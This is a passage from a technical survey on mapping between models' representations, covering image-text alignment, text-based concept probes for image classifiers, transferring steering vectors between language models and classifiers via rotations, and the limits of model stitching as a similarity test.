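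### Joining images and text with ASIF

An anchor can also be a matching pair, such as a photograph and its caption. *ASIF* (Norelli, Fumero and colleagues, 2022) uses such pairs to connect an image model to a text model without training either one. It describes a new photograph by its similarity to 1.6 million photographs, and a candidate caption by its similarity to the 1.6 million matching captions. If similar photographs tend to have similar captions, a photograph and its correct caption will have similar descriptions. The connection between the models therefore comes entirely from the captions and depends on what their writers chose to mention.

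Two adjustments make this work much better. First, Norelli and colleagues keep only the 800 highest similarities and set the rest to zero, because small chance similarities to a million irrelevant pairs would add up and outweigh the relevant ones. Second, they raise the remaining similarities to the eighth power, so that a similarity of 0.9 counts about 26 times as much as one of 0.6, instead of 1.5 times.

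To classify a photograph, the method uses a caption for each category and chooses the category whose caption has the relative representation closest to the photograph's. The table compares the method's ImageNet accuracy with that of CLIP and of LiT, which trains a text model to match an already trained image model.

| Method | Image-text pairs | ImageNet accuracy |
|---|---|---|
| CLIP | 400 million | 68.6% |
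| CLIP | 15 million | 31.3% |
| LiT | 10 million | 66.9% |
| ASIF, image model trained with labels | 1.6 million | 60.9% |
| ASIF, image model trained without labels | 1.6 million | 53.0% |

The comparison with CLIP favors ASIF, because CLIP learns everything from its image-text pairs while ASIF starts with two models already trained on other data. LiT is a fairer comparison because it also starts with a trained image model, and it scores six points higher than ASIF with about six times as many pairs. The gap between the two versions of ASIF suggests that the image model's earlier training on labels contributes several points.

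Each number in a description corresponds to one captioned photograph, so Norelli and colleagues can trace a decision to at most 800 of these pairs and remove a pair's influence by deleting its activations. However, the system has to store all the pairs and compare each new input with them, although their version with 1.6 million pairs took less than twice as long as CLIP.

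## Reading image models with concepts written as text

CLIP can replace ASIF's stored photographs and captions as the link to language, because its picture and text encoders already place a photograph near its caption. With a map from another image model's activations to CLIP's picture space, any phrase that CLIP's text encoder can process becomes a probe for that model. In *Text-To-Concept (and Back) via Cross-Model Alignment*, Moayeri, Rezaei and colleagues (2023) built such probes for image models trained only on ImageNet photographs, without any text.

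### Turning a phrase into a probe

CLIP is the source here, because the probe comes from its text encoder, and the image model is the target. Both models process the same ImageNet photographs. Least squares then fits a map from the image model's activation *y* to CLIP's picture embedding *x*:

*x* ≈ *Ny* + *q*

This step needs no labels or captions. To make a probe for "red food", Moayeri and colleagues put the phrase into several templates, such as "a photo of the large …", and average CLIP's text embeddings of the results. Call this average *t*. The score of a picture is the cosine between *t* and the mapped activation:

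score = *t·*(*Ny* + *q*) / (‖*t*‖ ‖*Ny* + *q*‖)

The numerator equals (*Nᵀt*)*·y* + *t·q*, so the phrase corresponds to the direction *Nᵀt* in the image model, as the rule for carrying probes requires. The constant *t·q* differs between phrases, so it matters when we compare how well several phrases describe one picture.

Moayeri and colleagues also tried the opposite direction, mapping the text embedding into the image model and comparing it with activations there. This worked less well, which they attribute to CLIP's smaller width. But this method also treats a probe as if it were an activation, the same mistake that ruined Sadeghi and Becker's probes in Gemma.

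The fitting data can be fairly narrow. In tests between image models, about a fifth of the ImageNet training photographs was enough, and so were the photographs from about a third of the categories. Photographs from the remaining categories presumably vary along many of the same directions, whereas arithmetic problems and trivia questions do not have many directions in common.

The training objective matters more. Moayeri and colleagues trained another set of maps to match each photograph with CLIP's text embedding of its category name. These maps were about 5 percentage points more accurate than the ordinary ones on tasks related to ImageNet, but 11 points less accurate on unrelated tasks, such as recognising textures and house numbers. This objective only favours preserving information that helps tell the 1,000 category names apart.

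### What the phrases could detect

To test the probes, Moayeri and colleagues wrote one phrase for each category in a task and assigned every picture to the category whose phrase scored highest. The image models had about 25 million parameters. The CLIP model had about 80 million and was trained on roughly 300 times as many pictures, so Moayeri and colleagues expected its performance to be an upper bound for the image models.

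The probes did best on broad categories, such as insects and carnivores, that group ImageNet's narrower ones. On one task with 17 such categories, vision transformers trained without labels reached 85% accuracy. In a few cases the mapped models beat CLIP, including on pictures unlike those in ImageNet. They did far better than chance on textures and shapes, but most barely beat it at reading digits.

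Most of the models named colours more accurately than CLIP, but this is weak evidence because the test had only 11 plain patches, one per colour, so each patch changes accuracy by nine points. Colour phrases did badly on real photographs. Moayeri and colleagues used a ResNet-50 and RIVAL10, a set of ImageNet photographs in ten categories with labels for 28 attributes. On average, a photograph with an attribute scored higher than one without it about 80% of the time. Phrases for parts of objects were the most reliable, and phrases for colours were the least.

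They then trained a linear classifier that received only the 28 scores. It identified the category of 93.8% of the photographs, compared with 94.5% for a classifier that received the true attribute labels. This doesn't prove that the scores measure the right attributes, because the ResNet's activations already separate these categories well and 28 arbitrary directions might also work. The new classifier can also make mistakes that the original ResNet might not make. For example, it mistook a truck for a ship, apparently because of the blue sky.

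### Decoding a vector into words

The same map can help name a vector whose meaning is unknown. The last layer of an image classifier has one weight vector per category. Moayeri and colleagues mapped these vectors into CLIP's space and passed them to ZeroCap, a captioning method that uses a CLIP embedding to guide the language model GPT-2. For each vector, GPT-2 completed the phrase "Image of a" with one word. Crowd workers judged the word relevant to photographs of the category for 92% to 95% of the vectors, depending on the classifier.

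This is an easy test in two respects. First, a broad word such as "bird" could be relevant to dozens of categories. Second, the method maps the weight vectors, which are probes, as if they were activations, and this probably works because a category's weight vector points roughly toward that category's typical activation. The word could be much less accurate for a direction that resembles no picture's activation.

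### The gap between CLIP's pictures and its text

Canizales, Gopinath and colleagues (2026) point out in *Concept-Based Abductive and Contrastive Explanations for Behaviors of Vision Models* that CLIP's image and text embeddings share a space but lie in separate cones within it. The effect is easy to see in three-dimensional embeddings.

| Item | Embedding | After subtracting the group's mean |
|---|---|---|
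| Photograph of a dog | (0.95, 0, 0.3) | (0, 0, 0.3) |
| Photograph of a cat | (0.95, 0, −0.3) | (0, 0, −0.3) |
| The word "dog" | (0, 0.95, 0.3) | (0, 0, 0.3) |
| The word "cat" | (0, 0.95, −0.3) | (0, 0, −0.3) |

The dog photograph has a cosine of 0.82 with the cat photograph and only 0.09 with the word "dog". Its cosine with the word "cat" is −0.09, so picking the word with the higher cosine still gives the right answer. But 0.09 looks like a failure unless you know what is normal between a picture and a phrase. When Moayeri and colleagues searched for pictures that show a concept, they therefore looked for scores well above the average for the phrase describing it.

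Canizales and colleagues subtract the means, as in the last column. Their text mean comes from about 13,000 words common in picture captions, and their picture mean comes from the dataset they are studying. The choice of dataset affects the result because subtracting the mean also removes whatever the pictures all have in common, such as the view from above in a collection of satellite pictures.

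### Does the explanation belong to the classifier?

A phrase with a high score may describe something that the activation encodes but the classifier does not use. For a photograph of a cat, for example, Text-to-Concept produced the explanation "cushions". Several later methods keep its affine map but are designed to find the phrases that matter for the prediction.

*Zero-Shot Textual Explanations via Translating Decision-Critical Features* (Yamauchi, Kera and Kawamoto, 2025) replaces the photograph with a synthetic picture. Its method, TEXTER, finds the six neurons that contribute most to the prediction and generates a picture that activates them strongly. (For transformers, it uses sparse autoencoder features instead of neurons.) It then runs the picture through the classifier, maps the activation to CLIP, and picks the closest of 130 candidate phrases written by other AI models. For the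 cat, it chose "whisker spots".

One of their checks, which doesn't involve CLIP, was to run the synthetic pictures through the classifier to see if it still predicted the same category. ResNet-50 did so 92% of the time using neurons. A vision transformer did so 11% of the time with neurons and 99% with autoencoder features. This validates only the pictures, not the phrases. TEXTER's phrases matched the synthetic pictures better than Text-to-Concept's did, which is unsurprising because TEXTER selected them for that match. Text-to-Concept's phrases matched the original photographs better.

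In another test, Yamauchi and colleagues revealed or hid the region of a photograph that each phrase refers to and measured the effect on the prediction. TEXTER's phrases did best on all five classifiers, though sometimes only narrowly, while Text-to-Concept's were often no better than random ones. However, the regions came from CLIPSeg, which is built on CLIP. Hiding a region also can't distinguish "snake body" from "scaly texture", because both can refer to the same region.

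The same three researchers tried a more direct measure a year later. Yamauchi, Kera and Kawamoto (2026), in *Zero-Shot Faithful Textual Explanations via Directional-Derivative Influence on Predictions*, ask what happens to the classifier's score for its predicted category when the activation moves slightly toward a phrase. They take the direction *v* in which the cosine with the phrase rises fastest and compute

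influence = ∇*g*(*y*)*·v* / ‖*v*‖

where *g* is the category's score and ∇*g* its gradient. If the last layer is linear, ∇*g* is just the category's weight vector. A negative influence means that more of the supposed reason would make the classifier less confident in the category. Their new method, FaithTrace, chooses the phrase with the highest influence. The table gives the share of 1,000 photographs for which the top phrase had a negative influence. DINO is a way of training image models without labels.

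| Classifier | Random phrase | Text-to-Concept | TEXTER | FaithTrace |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| ResNet-18 | 83% | 44% | 31% | 4% |
| ResNet-50 | 86% | 39% | 25% | 4% |
| DINO ResNet-50 | 77% | 35% | 30% | 2% |
| Vision transformer | 62% | 42% | 27% | 1% |
| DINO vision transformer | 79% | 49% | 63% | 4% |

FaithTrace's good results are almost guaranteed, because it picks phrases by the same measure, and through the same map, used to evaluate them. The figures for Text-to-Concept are more informative. Between a third and a half of its top explanations point in a direction that counts against the prediction.

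Surprisingly, moving toward the random phrases usually lowers the predicted category's score, even though they come from lists written to fit that category. One possible reason is the gap between pictures and text in CLIP's space. Moving toward any phrase also means moving from the picture cone toward the text cone. No real picture produces that change, and it may lower the category's score whatever the phrase says. If so, the measure partly reflects this gap in CLIP.

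Yamauchi and colleagues also describe a jay that a classifier mistook for a little blue heron. FaithTrace's explanation was "wetland habitat", and most of the training photographs of that heron show wetlands. The explanation is plausible, and one could test it without CLIP by putting the same jay on another background.

Canizales and colleagues instead remove concepts and watch for a change in the prediction. They map an activation to CLIP, erase the components along chosen phrases, map the result back, and run the classifier's last layer on it. They look for the smallest sets of concepts that are enough to preserve a prediction, or that change it when removed. For example, "harbour" was enough to preserve some "ship" predictions.

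The prediction could also change because the maps damage the activation. To check this, Canizales and colleagues trained native probes on labelled pictures and applied them before and after each step. The table shows the score for horns.

| Classifier | Original activation | Mapped to CLIP and back | Mapped back after erasing "horns" |
|---|---|---|---|
| ResNet18 | 0.77 | 0.65 | 0.42 |
| VGG19 | 0.99 | 0.44 | 0.28 |

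VGG19 loses more than half of its score in the round trip, before anything is erased, perhaps because the map compresses 4,096 numbers into 512. Erasure then lowers the remaining score by about a third in both classifiers. The paper's check required only that the score fall, so both classifiers passed. The evidence is also limited to a few concepts. The paper describes these pictures as having wings and no horns, which suggests that the two labels are swapped.

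VGG19 also had the most explanations that made no sense. Canizales and colleagues suggest that the poor maps may be responsible rather than the classifier's reasoning. An auditor using this method could easily blame the classifier for a fault in the map.

*Naming the Concepts Classifiers Rely On* (2026) depends on CLIP even more, because it uses CLIP's encoders to locate 25 phrases per category within each picture. The resulting map shows where CLIP responds to a phrase, which may not be where the classifier responds to it.

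### What a low score can mean

Moayeri and colleagues suggest that their models failed on digits because telling digits apart is of little use for ImageNet, so the models may never have learned it. That is plausible, but the photographs used to fit the maps were also from ImageNet. If few of them show digits, the map could have missed a difference that the activations do encode. CLIP itself struggled with handwritten digits, so the phrases may have been poor probes as well. Two checks can separate these explanations:

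| Explanation | Probe trained on labelled pictures in the image model | Same phrase, scored on CLIP's own picture embeddings |
|---|---|---|
| The image model doesn't encode the concept | Fails | Works |
| The map lost the concept | Works | Works |
| The phrase, or CLIP itself, is at fault | Works | Fails |

More than one explanation can be true at once, and then both checks may fail. A high score also needs checking, because the pairs used to fit the map can supply part of the concept.

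Some phrases are bad probes for reasons unrelated to the image model. For example, CLIP's text encoder often ignores negation, so a picture of a cat in a kitchen may score highly for "a cat that is not indoors". Moayeri and colleagues got better results by scoring "cat" and "indoors" separately and keeping pictures that scored high for "cat" and low for "indoors".

The right phrase may also be missing from the list. Canizales and colleagues test for this by erasing every concept in their vocabulary at once. If the classifier still makes the same prediction, it must be using something the vocabulary doesn't cover. This test needs no labels, whereas a native probe needs labelled pictures for each concept, which phrases were supposed to make unnecessary. A practical compromise is to train native probes for a few concepts and use them to estimate how much the map loses.

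## Steering an image classifier with vectors from a language model

CLIP already linked pictures and words before anyone fitted a map to it, but Murphy and Brostow used no such intermediary. They added vectors from language models to image classifiers trained only on photographs and numbered categories, to test whether the predictions would move toward the right category. They also transferred vectors from image classifiers to language models.

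### The Jacobian lens

The experiment needs a vector for each word in the language model and one for each category in the classifier. Murphy and Brostow obtained both with the Jacobian lens, a method that Gurnee and colleagues introduced in 2026. A Jacobian is a matrix that records how much each output number changes when each input number changes slightly. Write *h* for the activation at some layer and *h*ᴸ for the model's final state. The lens computes the Jacobian on many inputs and averages:

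*J* = average of ∂*h*ᴸ/∂*h*

In a language model, a change at one token can affect the final states of that token and all later ones, so the method adds up these effects before averaging.

A small displacement *δ* at the layer changes the final state by about *Jδ*. If *uₜ* is the output vector of word *t*, the word's score then changes by about

*uₜ·*(*Jδ*) = (*Jᵀuₜ*)*·δ*

This ignores the final normalisation, which rescales all the scores together. The J-lens vector of the word is *vₜ* = *Jᵀuₜ*. A displacement along *vₜ* raises the word's score more than any other displacement of the same length. For an image classifier, *uₜ* is the weight vector of a category, and the average is over patches of photographs instead of tokens.

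Suppose *J* has rows (2, 1) and (0, 1), and the output vectors are (1, 1) for "dog" and (1, −1) for "cat". The J-lens vectors are then (2, 2) and (2, 0). A step of length 1 along the "dog" vector raises the "dog" score by 2.83 and the "cat" score by 1.41. In general, steering toward word *s* changes the score of word *t* by *vₜ·vₛ*/‖*vₛ*‖, so the side effects of steering depend on the angles between J-lens vectors.

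*Verbalizing Multi-Token Concepts in LLMs* (2026) describes how the lens can also be used to read a model's activations by multiplying an activation by *J* and ranking the words by their scores. The top words are supposed to be those the model is ready to produce.

A J-lens vector turns a displacement into a score, so it is a kind of probe, but Murphy and Brostow use it as a steering vector. Steering with a probe can change features other than the intended one. In network C of the shapes-and-colours example, the shape probe is (1, −2) and the colour probe is (0, 1), so adding the shape probe to an activation raises the shape score by 5 but lowers the colour score by 2. In network A, which encodes the same facts, adding the shape probe does not change the colour score.

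Normalisation rules out such slanted copies in the transformers that Murphy and Brostow studied. RMSNorm, for example, divides each activation by its length before the next layers use it. If we stretched all activations along one axis, their lengths would change by different factors, and no matrix in the next layers could undo this. Only rotations, reflections and uniform scaling preserve the model's function. The angles between a model's J-lens vectors therefore depend on what the model computes, but they may still differ between two models.

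### Fitting a rotation

The orthogonal Procrustes method finds the rotation that best matches two sets of paired vectors. Let *xₜ* and *yₜ* be the J-lens vectors of word *t* in the source and target models, after subtracting each model's average over the fitting words. Among all matrices *R* that keep lengths and angles, the method chooses the one that minimizes

Σ ‖*yₜ* − *Rxₜ*‖²

To find *R*, one adds up the products *yₜxₜᵀ* and splits the resulting matrix into a rotation, a stretch and another rotation, *UΣVᵀ*. Leaving out the stretch gives *R* = *UVᵀ*. For networks A and B, the four pictures give a matrix with rows (0, −4) and (4, 0), which is a quarter turn combined with a stretch by 4, so *R* is the quarter turn.

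Balestriero and LeCun (2026), in *Proving and Improving the Platonic Representation Hypothesis with JEPAs*, show that pairs spanning all *k* dimensions of a space are enough to determine an exact rotation. If the match is imperfect, more pairs average out the errors. Murphy and Brostow's map sends to zero everything outside the directions covered by the words used to fit it.

### Between language models

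Murphy and Brostow first compared 23 language models from five families, with 160 million to 32 billion parameters. They calculated the similarities between the J-lens vectors of 1,456 words in each model, then used CKA to compare these similarities across models. Between models from different families, CKA rose from 0.50 at the first block of layers to 0.78 late in the models. CKA was 0.002 when they shuffled the words.

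Part of this agreement comes from the output vectors, which have a CKA of 0.64 without any Jacobian. When Murphy and Brostow kept the trained output vectors but gave the layers random weights, late-layer CKA was 0.57, so training the layers adds about 0.21. Word co-occurrence accounts for little of the total, since CKA was still 0.72 after Murphy and Brostow removed the similarities it predicts.

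The steering test used rotations fitted on 6,000 words to transfer the vectors of 300 other words, none of which shared a stem with any of the 6,000. It covered 56 ordered pairs of models from different families. The table compares the rotation with an unrestricted matrix fitted by ridge regression.

| Measure | Rotation | Unrestricted matrix | Target's own vector |
|---|---|---|---|
| Intended word comes first, middle layers | 95.5% | 91.7% | 98.2% |
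| Correlation with the own vector's side effects, middle layers | 0.78 | 0.85 | 1 |
| Correlation with the own vector's side effects, late layers | 0.72 | 0.78 | 1 |

Murphy and Brostow's headline result is that a rotation recovers 92% of the steering achieved by the best unrestricted linear map. This figure refers to side effects, on which the rotation scored 0.78 against the unrestricted map's 0.85, or 0.72 against 0.78. The rotation was slightly better than the unrestricted map at promoting the intended word in the middle layers. Rotations fitted on shuffled words had a correlation of zero or below.

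A rotation fitted on activations for single words can also transfer vectors for broader concepts. Murphy and Brostow took vectors for seven personality traits from chat models and transferred them with such rotations. The transferred vectors had 57% of the native effect on average (confidence interval 38% to 78%).

### Into classifiers trained without text

The 19 image classifiers were vision transformers with 6 million to 632 million parameters. Murphy and Brostow paired a classifier's J-lens vector for a category with a language model's J-lens vector for the category's name. They fitted each rotation on 582 to 588 names and tested it on 120 others.

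They also used WordNet, a database that arranges English words by meaning, to remove close relatives of the test categories from the fitting set. WordNet lists "beagle" and "basset", for example, as siblings under "hound". Without this step, the map could have mapped "beagle" well just by handling it like "basset".

To steer a classifier, they added the transferred vector to every patch in each of 500 photographs. The table shows how much the target category's score rose relative to the average score of the other categories. It also shows the same measure for names in language models.

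| Vector added | Language model to classifier | Classifier to language model |
|---|---|---|
| Carried by rotation | 3.10 | 3.11 |
| Carried by unrestricted matrix | 3.68 | 3.66 |
| Carried by rotation fitted on shuffled names | 0.06 | −0.01 |
| Target's own | 13.5 | 15.7 |

A rise of 3.10 multiplies the odds of the target category against a typical other category by about 22. The effect was positive for all 437 combinations of classifier and language model, in both directions. A few of the 23 language models had also learned from images, but the gains in the language models were similar across all of them, so these few cannot explain the result.

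Carried vectors still have a much weaker effect than the target's own vectors. Murphy and Brostow write in their abstract that a carried vector raises a category's score above almost all others. In their appendix, they report an average rank of 94 out of 1,000, up from 495 without steering, for the unrestricted matrix at a later layer. The category reached the top five on somewhat more than 20% of the photographs.

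One reason may be that the map was fitted on few category names. It can only produce mixtures of the target's vectors for those categories, so the carried beagle vector loses whatever sets a beagle apart from all of them, just as the map fitted only on red pictures lost colour.

The pattern of the gains fits this explanation. When a category's score rose, the scores of its WordNet siblings rose about two thirds as much, leaving a gain of 0.96 specific to the category. The target category beat all its siblings in 47% of tests, compared with 29% expected by chance. The vectors seem to carry information about the general kind of object, such as a hound, more reliably than about the specific category, such as a beagle.

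Murphy and Brostow also steered two systems trained on images together with text. The first was Qwen3-VL, which answers questions about images. When they added the carried difference between "elephant" and "dog" to half of an image showing two dogs, its answers identified an elephant in that half. Over 24 pairs of objects, this worked in 92% of tests. In the second system, the image generator SDXL, carried vectors replaced the requested object in 55% of images, compared with 89% for SDXL's own vectors and at most 0.2% for shuffled rotations and random directions. These effects are larger than those in the classifiers, but they are weaker evidence about transfer between models trained on different kinds of data, because both systems were also trained on text.

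### Is a rotation enough?

In *Thinking in Different Spaces*, Armstrong and colleagues conclude that language models do not differ by a rotation. Their rotations had an R² of −0.56 on TruthfulQA and −1.29 on GSM8K, worse than even the ridge regression they fitted on shuffled pairs. The two studies differ in several ways:

| | Murphy and Brostow | Armstrong and colleagues |
|---|---|---|
| Vectors mapped | One J-lens vector per word | One activation per question |
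| Centring before the rotation | Yes | None described |
| Fitting pairs | 6,000 | About 570 at most on TruthfulQA |
| Measure | Effect of steering | R² |
| Shuffled control | A rotation | Ridge regression with an offset |

Murphy and Brostow also fitted rotations to activations, using each word's average over many short texts. Rotated activation vectors had a side-effect correlation of 0.81, compared with 0.89 for the unrestricted matrix, so the rotation again recovered about 91% of the matrix's correlation, despite the different kind of vector. Averaging may have helped by removing variation due to context, which a single activation per question still contains.

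The choice of measure matters more, because a rotation cannot shrink predictions that are only partly right. Suppose its predictions have the correct mean, vary as much as the true activations, and have a correlation *ρ* with them. The squared error, in units of the target's variance, is 1 + 1 − 2*ρ*, so

R² = 2*ρ* − 1

Multiplying the same predictions by *ρ* would raise R² to *ρ*², and ridge regression can do this. At a correlation of 0.5, the rotation has an R² of 0, while the shrunken predictions have an R² of 0.25. At 0.22, the rotation's R² is −0.56, the figure for TruthfulQA, even though its predictions still contain some correct information. This scaling problem doesn't affect a steering test, because Murphy and Brostow set the length of each carried vector separately.

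A correlation of zero would give an R² of only −1, so the result for GSM8K needs a further explanation. A missing offset could lower R² that far by shifting every prediction, and Armstrong and colleagues attribute part of ridge regression's advantage to its offset. The shift would cancel in a steering vector, as with maps between subjects.

The small number of pairs probably contributes too. Llama 3.2 1B has 2,048 numbers per activation, so 570 questions leave most of the rotation undetermined. Armstrong and colleagues required their map to preserve lengths in all the target's dimensions, so it has to fill in the undetermined part arbitrarily, which adds errors on new questions.

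The shuffled control is also a different kind of map from the rotation, because it can predict roughly the average. A shuffled rotation can't do this and would score about −1 under the assumptions above. The real rotation scores higher than that on TruthfulQA.

Other studies also find that how well an alignment method performs depends on the measure. *Cross-Lingual Alignment Without Joint Training* (Zhou, Salhan and colleagues, 2026) used sentences with the same meaning to align language models that were each trained on a single language. Affine maps predicted activations with less error than rotations, but rotations were better at finding the matching sentence. When Zhou and colleagues put a rotated activation from an English model into a German model, the German model usually gave the English model's answer to a factual question. With image-text models, Gupta and colleagues found that centring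 mainly improved the cosine between matching vectors and hardly changed how well a rotation retrieved the right category. Maiorca cites work by Csiszárik and colleagues in which rotations aligned the later layers of image networks as accurately as general linear maps. Those networks differed only in their random starting values, so this is an easier case.

But the match is only approximate. Sadeghi and Becker's probes failed in Gemma 3 12B under the steering rule, which would have worked if the models differed only by a rotation. Gemma 3 models also had the lowest CKA with other families in Murphy and Brostow's comparison. Whitening each model's J-lens vectors before fitting the rotation raised the side-effect correlations from 0.78 to 0.84 in the middle layers and from 0.72 to 0.77 in the late ones, nearly as high as with the unrestricted matrix. So most of what the rotation misses seems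 to be unequal scaling along each model's own axes. A rotation is nearly enough for steering between language models, but predicting a model's activations also requires at least a scale and an offset.

### What the category names contribute

The classifiers never process text, but ImageNet's categories come from WordNet, so every training photograph belongs to a category with an English name. The map also relies on these names to pair the vectors.

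The names cannot account for everything, though, because the classifiers received only category numbers as labels. Ordinary classification training treats all wrong categories as equally wrong, so the classifiers must have learned from the photographs that a beagle is more like a basset than like a teapot. Before fitting any map, Murphy and Brostow compared each category's ten nearest neighbours in the classifiers with those in the language models. The overlap, corrected for chance, was 0.245. It fell to 0.068 when they shuffled names only within broad groups, so the models share finer distinctions than the one between animals and vehicles.

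Training on human categories seems to matter for this kind of transfer. Murphy and Brostow added linear classifiers to 14 DINOv2 and DINOv3 models, which had learned from photographs without labels. The overlap between their J-lens vectors and those of the language models was 0.140, lower than the 0.174 for the same networks with random layers. The overlap between activations was 0.215. These networks apparently represent similar relations between objects to those in the language models, but their directions toward human categories do not reflect those relations well. The video model V-JEPA 2 is a partial exception, because it also learned without labels but its J-lens vectors aligned with those of other video classifiers. However, Murphy and Brostow obtained its vectors through a larger classifier that its developers trained on labelled actions, and they did not test it against language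 models.

The experiment is therefore evidence that photographs and text can lead to similar relations among things people have already named and sorted into categories. It does not test concepts outside those categories. The map would still produce a vector for a word such as "jealousy", by mixing the vectors for the categories used to fit the map, and adding it would change the classifier's predictions. The classifier has no category for jealousy, so it has no native vector to compare with this one. The change in its predictions would not be evidence that it had learned anything about jealousy from photographs.

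## Stitching networks that share no information

A fitted map can produce sensible output in the target model even if the two models have learned nothing in common. The clearest evidence comes from stitching, which Chen and colleagues used to check their maps between language models and others use to test whether two networks are similar.

### The test and what people infer from it

In a stitched network, the sender supplies the early layers and the receiver supplies the late ones. Researchers freeze both and train only a small layer between them, the stitch, on a task such as classifying photographs. The stitching penalty is the loss of the combined network minus the loss of the receiver on its own. If the penalty is zero or less, the receiver's late layers do the task at least as well with the sender's stitched activations as with the receiver's own.

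*Understanding image representations by measuring their equivariance and equivalence* (Lenc and Vedaldi, 2014) introduced stitching layers to test whether two networks capture the same visual information. On its own, AlexNet, an ImageNet classifier, gets 43% of photographs wrong. When it received another network's activations unchanged, its error was above 99%. The table shows the error with a trained stitch. Places is a dataset of scene photographs.

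| Sender's training data | Stitched after layer 1 | After layer 3 | After layer 5 |
|---|---|---|---|
| ImageNet | 43% | 46% | 50% |
| ImageNet and Places | 43% | 47% | 52% |
| Places | 43% | 50% | 65% |

Lenc and Vedaldi concluded that early layers are generic and later ones are more specific to the task.

In *Revisiting Model Stitching to Compare Neural Representations*, Bansal, Nakkiran and Barak (2021) stitched image networks trained without labels into one trained with labels, and the error rose by at most about 5 percentage points. They argued that networks with very different representations would fail to stitch, so they took this as support for what they call the "Anna Karenina" scenario, in which all successful networks have similar internal representations, just as all happy families are alike in Tolstoy's novel.

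The stitch could learn the task by itself, so Bansal and colleagues kept it linear and tested it with an untrained sender. The untrained sender had a large penalty, especially at later layers. Insulla and colleagues also propose using an untrained sender to measure unwanted learning by the stitch.

In *Model Stitching*, Hernandez, Dangovski and colleagues (2023) found that late layers of a small image network could be stitched into much earlier layers of another with high accuracy. They suspected that the stitch produced activations different from those the receiver normally gets, which happened to give the right answers.

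### Classifying colours with a network for digits

Smith, Mannering and Marcu (2025), in *Functional Alignment Can Mislead*, tested the inference with networks known to rely on different information. They put handwritten digits on coloured backgrounds. One network learned to name the digit while the colours varied at random, so it had to use shape. Another learned to name the colour while the digits varied. Smith and colleagues then trained a stitch from the colour network to the shape network, using images in which every digit had its own colour. The stitched network was more accurate than the shape network alone at every depth.

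The colour network's activations might still have contained traces of the digits' shapes, so Smith and colleagues next removed the shapes. They trained the sender on plain patches of colour and the receiver on greyscale digits. They then trained and tested the stitch on colour patches, with each colour assigned to a digit. The stitched network reached 100% accuracy at every depth, compared with the receiver's 99.0% on real digits.

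They then replaced the sender with artificial activations, made by choosing ten random points, one per class, and scattering noise around each. A receiver trained on digits classified this noise at least as accurately as it classified digits. In another experiment, they stitched a digit classifier to itself but moved every label up by one, so that an image of a 7 counted as an 8. This also worked, especially in later layers. Although both halves came from the same network and held the same information, the stitch connected them wrongly without any loss of accuracy.

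The results were more mixed with larger networks. Stylized ImageNet, in the table, replaces the textures in photographs so that a network has to rely on shape.

| Sender | Receiver | Stitched before first block | Before third block | Before final layer | Receiver's own accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Clustered noise, 1,000 classes | ImageNet | 5% | 97% | 100% | 76% |
| ImageNet, 10 categories | Bird songs | 15% | 25% | 88% | 78% |
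| ImageNet | Stylized ImageNet | 58% | 62% | 74% | 60% |
| Stylized ImageNet | ImageNet | 11% | 18% | 49% | 76% |

The bird-song result is the weakest, though it sounds the most striking. The combination beats the receiver's 78% only when the stitch comes just before the final layer. Only one linear layer of the bird-song network remains at that point, so the stitch and receiver together are just a linear classifier on the ImageNet network's activations. Such a classifier would be expected to tell ten ImageNet categories apart. The noise result is much stronger, because the activations pass through several blocks of the ImageNet network and are still classified correctly.

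Smith and colleagues also stitched autoencoders, which compress a picture into a short vector with an encoder and rebuild it with a decoder. They joined an encoder for pictures of clothing to a decoder for handwritten digits. One version paired kinds of clothing with digits, such as bags with zeros and coats with ones. The other paired individual vectors from the two networks to minimize the total distance between partners. Both versions turned clothes into digit-like pictures, and stitching in an encoder for ordinary photographs also produced digit-like pictures. They show the pictures but report no accuracy figure for these cases. Pairing individual vectors gave clearer digits, probably because the other version paired pictures at random within each class and so learned to produce an average.

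Stitching is also unreliable for deciding which of two networks has better representations. On digits with matching colours, the shape network scored 97.8% alone and 99.9% with the colour-patch network as its sender. With the roles reversed, the colour-patch network's accuracy rose from 68.6% to 98.5%. By this test, each network would count as better than the other. Even stitching the shape network to itself raised its accuracy to 99.5%, so the stitch does more than align two sets of activations.

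### Why a linear layer can match unrelated clusters

Suppose the sender places red patches near (0, 0), green ones near (1, 0) and blue ones near (0, 1). The receiver places the digit 0 near (2, 2), 1 near (5, 2) and 2 near (2, 6). Colours have nothing to do with digits, but an affine map can connect them in any order we like. Here are two of the six possible pairings:

| Pairing | *y*₁ | *y*₂ |
|---|---|---|
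| Red to 0, green to 1, blue to 2 | 2 + 3*x*₁ | 2 + 4*x*₂ |
| Red to 1, green to 2, blue to 0 | 5 − 3*x*₁ − 3*x*₂ | 2 + 4*x*₁ |

Both maps are exact at the cluster centres. The first map sends a slightly different red, at (0.1, 0), to (2.3, 2), which is still close to the centre for 0, so new patches are classified correctly too.

The same is true of ten clusters. In nine or more dimensions, an affine map can send ten centres to any ten points, provided the centres don't all lie in an affine subspace of eight or fewer dimensions. There are 3,628,800 ways to pair ten colours with ten digits, and the labels used to train the stitch determine which one it learns. The sender only has to keep the classes apart, whatever they are and whichever features separate them.

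Smith and colleagues offer the same explanation. They tested it by widening the noise clusters to make them harder to separate. Doubling the radius reduced accuracy with a digit receiver from 99.7% to 96.0%, a small drop in the expected direction. Penalising the stitch's weights to keep it simple did not solve the problem either. With a mild penalty, accuracy was still 99.9% or more when a colour network fed a digit network, and stronger penalties also damaged a network stitched to itself.

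This shows that successful stitching is too weak a test to establish that the networks Bansal and colleagues compared are alike inside, though it doesn't prove that they are different.

### Matching activations instead of labels

One remedy is direct matching, which trains the stitch to predict the receiver's own activation on the same input rather than the labels. The affine maps between language models are fitted this way. For a red patch, the target is then the digit network's own activation on that patch, not just any activation that produces the answer "0". *Similarity and Matching of Neural Network Representations* (Csiszárik et al., 2021) had already compared the two ways of training a stitch, including between a network trained on ImageNet and one trained on faces.

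*How not to Stitch Representations to Measure Similarity* (Balogh and Jelasity, 2024) gives both methods a very easy test. Within a single network, a method should rate each layer as most similar to itself. Between two networks that differ only in their random starting values, it should rate each layer as most similar to the layer at the same depth. The table shows how often the methods did so.

| Measure | Same network, ResNet-18 | Same network, vision transformer | Two networks, ResNet-18 | Two networks, vision transformer |
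|---|---|---|---|---|
| Stitch trained on labels | 64% | 24% | 35% | 10% |
| Stitch fitted by direct matching | 100% | 100% | 66% | 12% |
| CKA | 100% | 100% | 96% | 35% |
| Chance | 12.5% | 8.3% | 12.5% | 8.3% |

A layer should be most similar to itself, but stitches trained on labels often gave a different layer a higher similarity score. Direct matching passed this test within a network and did better than label-trained stitches between two ResNets, but it was hardly better than chance between transformers.

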